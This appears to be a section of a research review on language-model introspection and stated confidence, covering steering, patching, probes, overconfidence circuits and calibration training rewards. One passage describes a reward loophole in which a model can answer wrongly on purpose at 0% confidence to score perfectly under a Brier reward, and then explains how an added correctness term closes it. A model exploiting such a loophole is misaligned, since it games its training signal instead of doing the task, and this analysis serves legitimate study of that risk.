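In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed a test that doesn't reward a general tendency to say yes. The prompt lists ten words. The researchers either inject a concept at one of them or inject nothing, and the model has to give the position of the affected word or answer "none". On trials with an injection, accuracy averaged over six ways of labeling the positions was 54% for Qwen3-4B, 44% for Llama-3.1-8B and 66% for Gemma-3-12B, compared with 10% for guessing a position at random.

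They found that the models' reports of position depend mostly on two sets of attention heads, the separate units of a model's attention mechanism. One set influences whether the model reports a position, and the other helps select which one. The researchers copied in the first set's outputs from an injection at one word and the second set's outputs from an injection at another. The models then named the second set's word in about 38% to 40% of trials and the first set's word in 3% to 5%.

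Zou and colleagues argue that this mechanism responds to concepts, not to anomalies in general. In the version with positions numbered in order, models located concepts 48% to 84% of the time but random directions of the same size at most 7% of the time. This gap looks larger because they used the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials, but did not select the random directions. Models also had low accuracy when a word was replaced with the concept word or a random word, without an injection. But in Llama and Gemma, the concepts were also injected right after the first layer, when the model has done very little processing. An injection there may be much like showing the model a word that doesn't exist, which a test with real words can't rule out.

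These studies show that the reports involve more than a bias toward "yes". Whether the mechanism counts as introspection depends partly on the definition. Zou and colleagues hold that detecting an anomaly can be introspection if the anomaly is internal and the report isn't a direct translation of it. Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model represents its own processing. For example, the same internal state should respond to different kinds of abnormal processing, and the model should use that state for something, such as hedging. The state should also be distinguishable from a simpler cue, such as an unusually large hidden state.

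### Applying the controls to confidence

Suppose a model's stated confidence correlates with its answer-token probability. Both could be low on hard questions simply because the questions look hard. Researchers can check how much of the correlation remains after accounting for what an outsider could see:

1. Collect a few thousand answers with the model's stated confidence and an internal signal for each. Keep some questions aside for testing.
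2. Train a predictor of the stated confidence that uses only the question, including its wording, length and topic.
3. Add another model's view of the question's difficulty, such as how often that model answers it correctly.
4. Add the text of the answer, including any hedging, and the other model's estimate of whether the answer is right.
5. Add the internal signal, and credit the model only with the improvement on the test questions.

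Here is an invented example. The internal signal alone explains 36% of the variation in stated confidence, which is a correlation of 0.6.

| Information available to the predictor | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Question | 30% |
| Question and outside difficulty | 42% |
| Question, outside difficulty and answer text | 50% |
| All of these and the internal signal | 56% |

The signal adds only 6 percentage points. The other 30 could have come from cues or from the model's own uncertainty, because a model that used its uncertainty would also tend to report low confidence on questions that look hard. The procedure can therefore underestimate how much the model uses its uncertainty. It can also overestimate this if the outside predictor is weak and misses cues that the model used, so the predictor needs plenty of training examples and a capable second model.

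It also helps to choose questions for which the cues and the signal imply different levels of confidence. Suppose the outside predictor predicts a confidence of 80 on two questions about capital cities, but the model gives its answer a probability of 0.95 on one and 0.55 on the other. If the model reports about 80 for both, and this pattern holds across hundreds of such pairs, its reports probably don't draw on that probability.

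A model might lower its confidence whenever a question looks strange, so the gaslight experiment suggests a similar check. Researchers can ask easy questions in odd forms, such as "wht is teh captial of Frnace", and hard questions in ordinary ones. If the model answers the misspelled question correctly and with high token probability but still reports low confidence, its report reflects how strange the text looks.

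All of these checks can miss a cue that nobody thought of. Researchers can avoid that problem by keeping the text fixed and steering the hidden states behind the confidence report. As with injected concepts, though, a changed report would not by itself show that the model was monitoring its uncertainty.

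## Tracing how stated confidence is computed inside the model

Researchers can test which of an open model's hidden states its stated confidence depends on by changing those states while keeping the text fixed. Kumaran and colleagues ran the most thorough set of these experiments to find out when a model computes the confidence it reports, and whether that confidence is anything more than the probability of its answer tokens.

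### Computed on request or stored in advance

They compared two hypotheses about when the model computes its confidence. Under the just-in-time hypothesis, the model computes it from the question and the answer only once the prompt asks for a rating. Under the cached retrieval hypothesis, the model computes a confidence signal as soon as the answer is complete, stores it in the hidden states next to the answer, and retrieves it when the prompt asks for a rating.

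The two can be told apart because a token's hidden states can draw on earlier tokens but never on later ones. The main prompt had these parts, in order:

1. The question.
2. The word "Answer" and a colon (the answer colon).
3. An answer the model had given in an earlier run.
4. A newline.
5. Instructions of more than a hundred tokens, asking for one of the ten confidence phrases also used in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, a study of abstention.
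6. A final colon, after which the model writes the phrase.

The newline comes before the instructions, so its hidden state can't reflect the request for a rating. If changing that state raises or lowers the rating, the model must already have stored something related to confidence in it.

The main model was the chat version of Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. It answered trivia questions without reasoning first, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71.

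### Steering, patching and ablation

To steer the model, Kumaran and colleagues needed a direction in its hidden states that stood for confidence. They took 25 correct answers that the model had rated "Almost certain" and 25 correct answers that it had rated "No chance", and subtracted the average hidden state of the low-rated answers from that of the high-rated ones. They scaled the result to 6% or 15% of the hidden state's size.

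Adding this direction at the newline raised the model's stated confidence and subtracting it lowered that confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon also changed stated confidence, but the effect peaked later, in layers 30 to 35, as cached retrieval predicts. Steering at the token just after the newline or at the answer colon had no effect.

Steering the model's internal state strongly enough could change the output just by disrupting the model. The paper describes the steered states as within the natural range, but at the stronger setting, the steered and original states were farther apart than 95% of natural pairs. Equally strong steering at the token after the newline had no effect, which is better evidence against disruption.

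Patching damages the model's processing and then restores one piece of it. The researchers replaced the answer's tokens, before the first layer, with averages over other answers, which removed the information about what the answer was. The model's stated confidence fell to "No chance". They then copied in the newline's hidden state at layer 25 from an undamaged run, which recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence. At that rate, stated confidence that had fallen from 0.85 to 0.05 would rise only to about 0.24. Restoring the token after the newline recovered nothing. Restoring the final colon in late layers recovered nearly all the lost confidence, but this was inevitable because the model generates the confidence phrase directly from that state.

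The partial recovery is unsurprising because the rest of the damage was still spreading through every other token and layer. Kumaran and colleagues regard cached retrieval as the dominant mechanism but allow that it may be one of several that overlap.

Patching shows that the newline's state can raise the reported confidence, but not that the report depends on it. To test this with an ablation, the researchers replaced that state with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence answers. This partly disrupted the reports, again most strongly at layer 25. The same ablation had no effect in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before answering, although patching the newline still changed its reports. Probes found about as much information about stated confidence in the last token of Magistral's reasoning as in the newline, so the model could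 probably use that copy instead.

### Swapping states between questions

The newline might store only the answer, with later layers computing confidence from it. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues copied the newline's state from one question to another of similar length. Copying the state from a low-confidence answer to a high-confidence one lowered the confidence rating, and the reverse swap raised it. These changes peaked at layer 26 and exceeded the disruption from swapping states between answers with similar confidence.

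The newline's state therefore carries something related to confidence, but this could be a cue from the input. Low-confidence answers probably came mostly from harder questions, so the state might reflect how obscure the question is rather than whether the answer looks wrong. The steering direction has the same weakness, although building it from only correct answers reduces the problem a little.

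In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma its own answers, asked whether each was correct, and then let it answer again. They also estimated from the question how likely Gemma was to know the answer. Even after they accounted for this estimate, Gemma's internal state at the newline improved predictions of whether it would change its answer, so the state seems to carry information about more than the question's difficulty.

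### Blocking the routes between tokens

Researchers can stop one token from reading another by setting the attention between them to zero. Kumaran and colleagues measured how often this changed the first token of the model's report. These are the approximate results with the ten-phrase prompt:

| Route blocked | Reports changed |
|---|---|
| Final colon reading the question and answer | 10% |
| Final colon reading the token after the newline (control) | 10% |
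| All later tokens reading the newline | 20% |
| All later tokens reading the answer | 70% |
| All later tokens except the newline reading the answer | 40% |

Blocking only the final colon from reading the newline had no effect in this prompt. The researchers suspected that the information was passing through the long instructions, so they tried a much shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. In the short prompt, blocking the final colon from reading the newline changed about 21% of reports, with the peak in layers 30 to 36. Blocking the newline from reading the answer changed about 20%, with the peak in layers 22 to 28. Blocking the final colon from reading the question and answer still had no more effect than the control. So in the short prompt, at least some of the information goes from the answer to the newline and then to the final colon.

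This counts against the simplest version of just-in-time computation, in which the model computes the rating entirely at the final colon, from the question and answer. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that it rules out just-in-time computation, but in the long prompt, more than a hundred tokens of instructions come between the newline and the final colon. These tokens can also attend to the answer, so the model could compute a rating there, after the request, and pass it on to the colon. When the newline was the only later token that could attend to the answer, 40% of reports still changed. About half of the effect above the control level remained, so other routes seem to matter a good deal.

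The experiments support the claim that the model evaluates a finished answer as it reads it, before it reaches the request for a rating. They don't quite show that the model computes its confidence while it is answering, because the researchers pasted the answer into a new prompt. That prompt begins by introducing a question and the model's earlier answer, whereas the original prompt began with the confidence instructions. Because the preceding text differed, the model's state at the newline would not match its state in the original run.

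### What the stored signal adds to token probabilities

Token probabilities predicted Gemma's stated confidence poorly, which suggests that it isn't simply a readout of them. Kumaran and colleagues used six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, including the average, the lowest and the first token's. Together they explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and adding the newline's hidden state explained another 38%. For comparison, Gemma's ratings of the same answers under two arrangements of the prompt shared about 40% of their variation (a correlation of 0.63).

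The 38% comes from layer 40, where the newline's contribution was largest. At the final colon, the model seems to read from the newline mostly in layers 30 to 36, so we can't tell from this figure how much of this information the model used in its report.

The paper describes the extra information at the newline as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. However, information that predicts the model's stated confidence may not necessarily predict whether its answer is right. Kumaran calculated how much each measure contributed to predicting correctness in four models answering multiple-choice questions. Answer-token probability alone accounted for 42% to 87% of what the measures could explain together, whereas the median contribution unique to stated confidence was 2%. The part of stated confidence not shared with token probability was close to chance at separating right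 answers from wrong ones, but it still predicted whether the model would later stand by its answer. Much of what the newline adds may therefore be about the model's readiness to commit to its answer.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) compared two directions in a model's hidden states, one that predicts its accuracy and one that predicts its stated confidence. The study mainly used the base versions (before chat training) of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with three kinds of prompt. One asked the model to solve a problem, another asked it to rate its chance of success without attempting the problem, and the third asked for both a solution and a rating.

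To measure accuracy, the researchers had the model answer each question 50 times and recorded the share it got right. They fitted one probe to predict this share from the hidden state at the end of the solving prompt, and another to predict stated confidence from the hidden state at the end of the rating prompt. In Qwen, the probes explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence on new questions.

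Miao and Ungar then compared the two sets of probe weights using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The cosine stayed below 0.04 in every layer. They conclude that the model has the information it needs to report its confidence accurately but doesn't use it.

For a second comparison, they subtracted the average hidden state of low-confidence cases from that of high-confidence cases, and did the same for low- and high-accuracy cases. With the rating prompt, the cosine between the two differences reached +0.26, at layer 21. With the prompt that asked for both a rating and a solution, it fell as low as −0.63, at layer 15. They call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that solving a problem interferes with judging confidence in it.

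The experiment doesn't support that explanation very well. The combined prompt asked for the rating before the solution, and the researchers read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, so the model hadn't written any reasoning yet. The prompts also end differently, the rating prompt at "Confidence:", where a number comes next, and the combined prompt at an instruction for formatting the final answer. The reversal shows that the relation between the two directions depends heavily on the prompt, but it's unclear whether reasoning has anything to do with it.

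Steering Llama along a confidence direction moved its average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%. To remove the influence of question difficulty, the researchers built this direction by comparing the same question under different instructions, some of which told the model to assume it was probably wrong. But this also removes most of the influence of the model's own uncertainty about the question, which the instructions should hardly affect. The resulting direction controls how high a number the model gives, whatever the question.

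Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to set the steering strength for each question. On mathematics, this cut the ECE of stated confidence from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. The method is useful, but the researchers supplied the link between the accuracy signal and the report, using a probe trained on graded answers, so the result doesn't show whether the model could have made that link itself.

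### Right angles do not mean unrelated signals

Two probes' readings can be correlated even when the cosine between their weights is zero. Suppose a hidden state consists of just two numbers, x₁ and x₂. Across questions, x₁ equals the model's accuracy and x₂ equals its stated confidence, both standardized to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the two correlate at 0.8. The accuracy probe will learn the weights (1, 0) and the confidence probe will learn (0, 1). The cosine between the weights is 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0, but the probes' readings are x₁ and x₂ themselves, which correlate at 0.8.

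In general, for weights u and v, the correlation between the readings is

correlation = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. This equals the cosine for all weights only if the numbers in the hidden state are uncorrelated and vary equally. The hidden states in this study were nothing like that, since 200 dimensions contained more than 96% of their variance.

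The cosine also depends on how researchers find the directions. In the example, subtracting the average low-accuracy state from the average high-accuracy state gives a direction proportional to (1, 0.8), because x₂ tends to rise with x₁. Doing the same for confidence gives (0.8, 1). The cosine between these directions is 1.6 / 1.64, or about 0.98, while the probe weights gave zero on the same data. This may partly explain why Miao and Ungar got a cosine of +0.26 from differences in averages and almost zero from probe weights.

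A single pair of directions might miss structure that the two signals share, so in an appendix they found ten directions for accuracy and ten for stated confidence, this time in matched hidden states, and ran four analyses. We can check each analysis against the two-number example, where we know the signals are strongly related.

| Analysis | Result in the example | Result in the paper |
|---|---|---|
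| Average angle between the two sets of directions | 90° | 76° to 80° (random sets: 79°) |
| Predictive power left after removing the other signal's directions | 100% | 96–99% for confidence, 72–96% for accuracy |
| Highest correlation between readings from the two sets | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Variation in one signal explained by the other's directions | 64% | At most 5.6% |

The angles and the removal test can't show that accuracy and stated confidence are separate, because strongly related signals would pass both. The other two analyses would have detected the relation in the example, and in the real model they found only a weak one. An explained variation of 5.6% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24. These two analyses, rather than the cosine, still support the conclusion that accuracy and stated confidence are mostly separate, at least in this setting. However, the accuracy directions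 in the appendix explained at most about 30% of the variation in accuracy, compared with up to 55% for the full probe, so the comparison may have left out a good part of the accuracy signal.

Even a correlation of zero between two signals in one layer wouldn't show where the report comes from, because the model could read a signal at one token and write the result in a different direction at another. Only an intervention can test whether it does. The same caution applies to the error-detection paper by Kumaran and colleagues, who found a cosine of 0.007 between the probe for errors and the probe for whether the model has the answer, and took this as confirmation that the two are independent. Their regression, which included both signals, is better evidence.

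### Circuits that push confidence up

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that make its confidence too high, using the chat versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They measured how strongly a model leaned toward high numbers by taking the scores it gave to numbers such as 70 and 90 just before writing its confidence, and subtracting the scores it gave to numbers such as 10 and 30. They then replaced a wrong answer in the prompt with the correct one, kept the cases where this sharply lowered the model's confidence, and traced which connections inside the model produced the change.

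A small circuit accounted for most of the preference for high numbers. Removing the 3,000 most important of the 527,743 connections counted between Qwen's components eliminated 75% to 79% of the preference. The main components were in the middle and late layers, and eight of Qwen's ten most important components were the same for all three sets of questions.

A control experiment on Qwen suggests why inserting the correct answer lowered confidence. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, the model had answered "architect". The researchers replaced this with the correct "politician", the plausible but wrong "priest", or the unrelated "board game". Across many such questions, the preference for high numbers fell by 8.5 points with correct answers, 7.7 with plausible wrong ones and 8.7 with unrelated ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the circuit responds to the answer the model has committed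 to and is largely insensitive to whether that answer is correct.

The circuit may still be sensitive to the model's own uncertainty. In all these cases the model had preferred a wrong answer, so it presumably found the correct one unlikely. A signal that tracked how likely the model found each answer would also drop when "architect" became "politician". But such a signal should drop much further for "board game" than for "priest", and the difference was small.

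Steering the ten most important components reduced the ECE on one dataset from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama. But lowering every report toward the model's average accuracy also reduces ECE, and a standard method that only rescales the reported numbers reduced Llama's to 0.008. The circuit therefore helps explain why stated confidence is so high, but these figures don't show that steering it makes confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

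*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) compared three ways of expressing uncertainty in Qwen3-4B. The model read short stories in which, for example, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box. It should be certain if the story rules out two boxes and uncertain if the story rules out only one. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of the uncertain stories when it answered in words such as "is" or "might", 27% when it could say "I don't know", and 80% when it rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

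They then looked for features that made the model write "might" or "could" instead of "is". Certainty was the default, supported by many features that were active in both kinds of story. Uncertainty depended on a small, dedicated set of features that had to override this default. When the researchers suppressed the top 20 uncertainty features, the model went from expressing uncertainty in 99% of the stories it had handled correctly to expressing it in none. Suppressing the top 20 certainty features had no effect.

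Strengthening the uncertainty features corrected errors in some formats much better than in others:

| Format | Errors corrected |
|---|---|
| Words such as "might" | 32 of 34 |
| "I don't know" | 30 of 82 |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 1 of 241 |

In the rating format, the model already gave "5" an average probability of 0.95 on these errors, and the features barely changed that probability. The comparison is biased toward words, because the researchers chose the features for their effect on words like "might". The stories also test whether the text settles a question, rather than whether the model knows a fact. Still, the results suggest that a signal of uncertainty can affect a model's words without affecting its numbers, so a poor numerical report doesn't prove that the signal is absent.

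### Reconciling a stored signal with separate directions

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* treats the findings of Kumaran, Miao, Zhao and their colleagues as evidence of a readout failure, in which the internal signal exists but the model's stated confidence doesn't reflect it faithfully. Its own baseline fits this description. In Gemma 3 4B, a probe on a middle layer at the last token of the answer had an AUROC of 0.837, compared with 0.554 for stated confidence. The first two papers studied quite different situations, so their findings can look contradictory. One finds that stated confidence draws on an internal evaluation, while the other finds that it is nearly unrelated to internal accuracy.

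| | Kumaran and colleagues | Miao and Ungar |
|---|---|---|
| Main models | Chat model, 27 billion parameters | Base models, 7 to 8 billion parameters |
| What the model rates | An answer it can see | Its chance of solving a problem it hasn't attempted |
| Where researchers read the state | After the answer | At the end of the prompt, before any answer |
| Comparison with stated confidence | Answer-token probabilities | Share of 50 attempts that were right |

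The prompts in Miao and Ungar's main experiments contained no answer, so they could not have found the stored signal, which forms when the model reads its answer. Their results therefore don't count against it. The larger chat model may also have learned to link its reports to its internal states in ways that the base models had not.

The two papers also use "internal signal" to mean different things. The interventions on Gemma show that the report depends on a stored state, whatever that state represents. The probe comparisons test whether the report resembles the model's internal estimate of its chance of being right. A report can depend on a stored state that is only loosely related to accuracy, and Kumaran found something like this in Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. In the state just after the answer, the direction for whether the model would later commit to its answer was nearly at right angles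 to the direction for whether the answer was correct. The near-zero cosine proves little by itself, but it agrees with the finding that stated confidence added almost no information about correctness beyond what token probability provided.

The circuit studies could describe a later stage of the same process. Zhao and colleagues traced the preference for high numbers at the last token before the report, which corresponds to the final colon in Gemma's prompt. The model may retrieve a stored evaluation and then add a habitual bias toward high numbers. Nobody has yet traced both in the same model, so this is a guess. An experiment could test it by steering the activations at the newline with and without the bias, and checking whether the report follows the stored evaluation more closely when the bias is removed.

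It would also help to repeat the accuracy comparison on Gemma at the newline, with the answer in view, and to repeat the newline experiments on base models. All the experiments on hidden states used open models of 3 to 31 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the largest commercial models work the same way inside.

### Is the stored signal second-order?

Neuroscientists call confidence first-order if it comes from the same signal that produced the decision, and second-order if it comes from a partly separate evaluation. Answer-token probability looks first-order. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, in simple perceptual and memory tasks, the gap between the scores a model gives to its possible answers behaves like a direct readout of the evidence for its decision. The paper suggests that stated confidence may add a second stage of evaluation.

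In error-detection experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma accepted 68% of its own wrong answers when asked to check them. Token probability did not predict which wrong answers it would accept (AUROC 0.48), but stated confidence did (0.74), and a probe on the newline did better still (0.96). So the model seems to evaluate its answer in a way that is partly separate from producing it. Kumaran and colleagues also argue that a purely first-order system could never detect its errors, because the answer it chose is always the one it found most probable. This claim is too strong, because the most probable answer can still have a probability of only 0.2, in which case the system could reasonably conclude that it was probably wrong.

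Under Singh and colleagues' stricter definition, a second-order state must represent the model's own processing. Judging whether "Sydney" correctly answers "What is the capital of Australia?" is a judgment about Australia rather than about the model's own processing. Gemma can also judge answers it never gave, and it was better at rejecting those than at spotting its own mistakes, even when the substituted answers were plausible. This looks more like a general ability to check answers than an ability to monitor how it arrived at them.

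Kumaran and colleagues cite one result as evidence for a second-order account in the neuroscientific sense, but it counts against a second-order account in the stricter sense. The hidden state at the answer colon produces the first token of the answer, so it encodes the relative strength of "Sydney" and "Canberra" as candidates. Steering or ablating that state didn't change the model's stated confidence. If stated confidence came from monitoring how the model chose its answer, these interventions should have changed that confidence. The evidence isn't conclusive, because each intervention changed only one layer, and later tokens could still have used information from the others.

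A more direct test would keep "Sydney" in the text and change the hidden states at the answer colon so that "Canberra" became almost as probable. If stated confidence then fell, the report would depend on the relative probabilities of the candidate answers when the model chose one. Researchers would have to check that they hadn't just given the model new information about Australia's capital, since that would lower its confidence even if it didn't monitor its own uncertainty.

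## Training a model to state its confidence

Most of the models discussed so far were not specifically trained to state their confidence. Such training often makes the reports much better calibrated. Researchers must choose which number the model should learn to state for each answer (the target), how to teach it, and how to score the result. None of these choices guarantees that the model will draw on its own uncertainty, because it can also score well by relying on less informative sources.

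### An early attempt with GPT-3

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to state its confidence in answers to arithmetic questions. They divided the questions into narrow types, such as adding numbers of a certain length, and measured GPT-3's accuracy on 100 questions of each type. They used that accuracy as the target confidence for every answer of that type. If GPT-3 got 30% of one kind of subtraction question right, it learned to write "30%" after every answer of that kind, including the correct ones.

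The about 10,000 training examples covered mainly addition and subtraction. The researchers then tested GPT-3 on multiplication and division, and on questions with several right answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208". The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Source of confidence | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence after training | 0.220 | 0.155 |
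| Answer-token probability, no training | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| Probability of "True" after training | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| The same number for every answer | 0.341 | 0.153 |

Stated confidence was clearly best on the questions with several right answers. On multiplication and division it did no better than a constant.

Lin and colleagues argue that GPT-3 learned to express uncertainty it already had. To check whether it was relying on obvious cues instead, they fitted a simple model to the operation, the number of digits and the number format. This model scored 0.177 on multiplication and division, worse than the 0.127 for GPT-3's stated confidence, but the two were almost level on the other questions (0.297 and 0.290). So these cues don't fully explain GPT-3's stated confidence. But GPT-3 could have met every training target just by recognizing the type of question, since all questions of a type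 had the same target.

### Choosing the target

Suppose a model answers the question about Australia's capital ten times, giving "Sydney" six times and "Canberra" four times. A researcher who wants to teach it how confident to be in "Sydney" has at least three options:

- **Right or wrong on this attempt.** The target is 0%, because "Sydney" is wrong.
- **Accuracy over many attempts.** The target is 40%, for "Sydney" and "Canberra" alike.
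- **Agreement among samples.** The target is 60%, the share of answers that were "Sydney".

Agreement among a model's answers to the same question can be measured without an answer key, but training on it teaches the model to be confident in mistakes it makes consistently. Accuracy over many attempts measures how well the model does on the question, but it sets the same confidence target for right and wrong answers. The result of a single attempt distinguishes them, but it is a much noisier target.

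Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, average the first two targets. "Sydney" would then have a target of 20% and "Canberra" a target of 70%. The average target over the ten answers is still 40%, so averaging them doesn't distort the model's overall confidence on the question.

Another option is to use a probe's score as the target, which trains the report directly on an internal signal. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, compared this with other targets. They had Qwen3-14B answer trivia questions, replaced the confidence stated in its responses with the target, and fine-tuned the base version of the model on the edited responses. They also tested *ConfTuner*, which trains the confidence number with a version of the Brier score on single attempts.

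| Target | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No confidence training | 0.178 | 0.825 |
| Right or wrong on one attempt (ConfTuner) | 0.048 | 0.913 |
| Accuracy over many attempts | 0.093 | 0.878 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.063 | 0.876 |
| Probe score for each answer | 0.024 | 0.928 |
| Average probe score for the question | 0.012 | 0.930 |

The ConfTuner result comes from a single run that started from the chat version of the model, so it can't be compared cleanly with the other results, which differ from one another only in the target.

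Accuracy over many attempts produced the worst calibration of any training target, even though it estimated how often the model would be right more closely than the probe did. Xi and colleagues suggest that this is because the model can learn to approximate a probe's score, which depends only on the hidden state. Measured accuracy also varies in ways the hidden state doesn't encode, and the model can only memorize that variation.

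This is some of the best evidence that training can connect a report to an internal signal, but the signal mostly reflected the question rather than the particular answer. The probe ranked right answers above wrong ones to the same question with an AUROC of only about 0.65, and averaging its scores over each question did not make them less accurate. In a multiple-choice version, confidence from every source stayed high, between 0.65 and 0.89, when the model gave the same wrong answer regardless of the order of the options.

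### Teaching by example or by reward

In supervised fine-tuning, researchers train the model on finished responses that contain the target confidence number, adjusting its parameters to make that number more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answer and confidence number, a formula scores the response, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

Supervised fine-tuning is simpler, but its confidence targets are based on the model's accuracy before training, so they go out of date if that accuracy changes. Reinforcement learning scores the model's current answers, so its stated confidence can adjust as its accuracy changes. A serious limitation of reinforcement learning is that it can only reinforce confidence numbers the model already writes at least occasionally.

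### Why the Brier score rewards the true probability

Suppose that, given the information the model uses, its answer has a probability p of being right. If it states a confidence of c, its Brier score is (1 − c)² when the answer is right and c² when it is wrong. The expected score is therefore

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The model's report has no effect on p(1 − p), so the lowest expected score comes from setting c equal to p. If p is 0.7, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, reporting 90% gives 0.25 and reporting 100% gives 0.30. This result depends on squaring the gap between confidence and outcome. Without squaring, reporting 70% would give an expected score of 0.42 and reporting 100% would give 0.30, so the model would do better by exaggerating its confidence. Statisticians call a score that favors reporting the true probability a proper scoring rule.

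An answer is either right or wrong, so p is a probability only relative to the incomplete information the model uses. Better information lowers the average of p(1 − p) and so allows a better Brier score, but the score does not depend on where that information came from.

### A good score does not reveal its source

A model might answer questions on two equally common topics, with 90% accuracy on one and 40% on the other. If it always reports its overall accuracy of 65%, its expected Brier score is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. If it instead reports its accuracy on the question's topic, the score falls to (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 2 = 0.165.

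Now suppose the model also has some information about individual questions. It can split the questions on the harder topic into two halves, and it answers 70% of one half correctly and 10% of the other.

| Information used | Confidence stated | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 65% | 0.2275 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Topic | 90% or 40% | 0.165 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Topic and, on the harder one, the question | 90%, 70% or 10% | 0.12 | 0 | 0.86 |

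All three ways of reporting are perfectly calibrated. The one based on topic needs no knowledge of individual questions, and anyone with the model's record could produce the same reports. Yet its AUROC of 0.77 is in the middle of the range that *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* found in published results on factual questions. The further improvement to 0.12 wouldn't prove self-knowledge either, because an outsider might also see which questions on the harder topic are easy. Researchers therefore still need to compare the trained model with an outside predictor.

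### Rewarding correctness and calibration together

Training on the Brier score alone has an obvious loophole. A model can give an answer that is certain to be wrong, report 0% confidence and get a perfect score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close it by adding a point for being right. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses

reward = z − (c − z)²,

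where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer stated at 90% earns 0.99, and a wrong one stated at 90% loses 0.81.

If the model reports its true probability p of being right, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². With honest reporting, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average and one with a 40% chance earns 0.16. A deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence earns nothing. The model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting that probability.

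*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) gives the same reward a practical meaning. Suppose a user accepts an answer only when the stated confidence is at least t, gaining 1 − t if it is right and losing t if it is wrong. The user's average score over all thresholds t from 0 to 1, weighted equally, is exactly half the RLCR reward.

Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each with eight paragraphs. Two paragraphs were needed to answer each question, and the researchers had removed one or both from some of the questions. The model could therefore learn to lower its confidence when evidence was missing, as any reader could. The test questions below included both of the needed paragraphs.

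| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, confidence from a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with little loss of accuracy. The model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a number, but most of the improvement came from the reward. Without the analysis, the ECE was still only 0.09, whereas the model trained for correctness alone had an ECE of 0.34 even with an analysis.

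The gains in discrimination are smaller. The answer-token probabilities of the model trained only for correctness were badly calibrated, but their AUROC was 0.72, higher than that of RLCR's stated confidence. On mathematics, RLCR scored 0.67 and the separate classifier 0.78. With two other starting models, OLMo 2 and Qwen3-8B, RLCR scored only 0.58 on HotpotQA in both cases, compared with 0.51 and 0.53 after training for correctness alone. Large gains in calibration with small gains in discrimination are what we'd expect if the model had mostly learned its average accuracy and a few broad cues.

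More training doesn't seem to help. Xu and colleagues found that a separate predictor outperformed an RLCR model's reports, and when they trained that model for longer, they saw no consistent improvement. The Brier score determines the best report for the information a model uses, but training on it doesn't guarantee that the model will learn to use all the information it has.

Several later papers use this reward or a close variant. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) uses an algebraically equivalent formula and also found lower confidence on wrong answers. *RL-ARC* (2026) also has the model state its confidence in its reasoning. Others try to fix specific failures.

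### Collapse to a few values

Wang and colleagues found that before any confidence training, Qwen3-8B and two other models reported confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. When they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC didn't rise during training. The model kept using a few confidence values and mainly changed how often it used each one.

They explain this by how reinforcement learning updates a model. If the model writes confidence value i with probability πᵢ, the push on that value is

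πᵢ × (expected reward for value i − average expected reward).

If a model writes one confidence value in 1 of every 1,000 responses and another in half of them, and both earn the same reward, training reinforces the first only 1/500 as much as the second. Low values might be right for hard questions, but the model rarely writes them and so hardly learns to use them.

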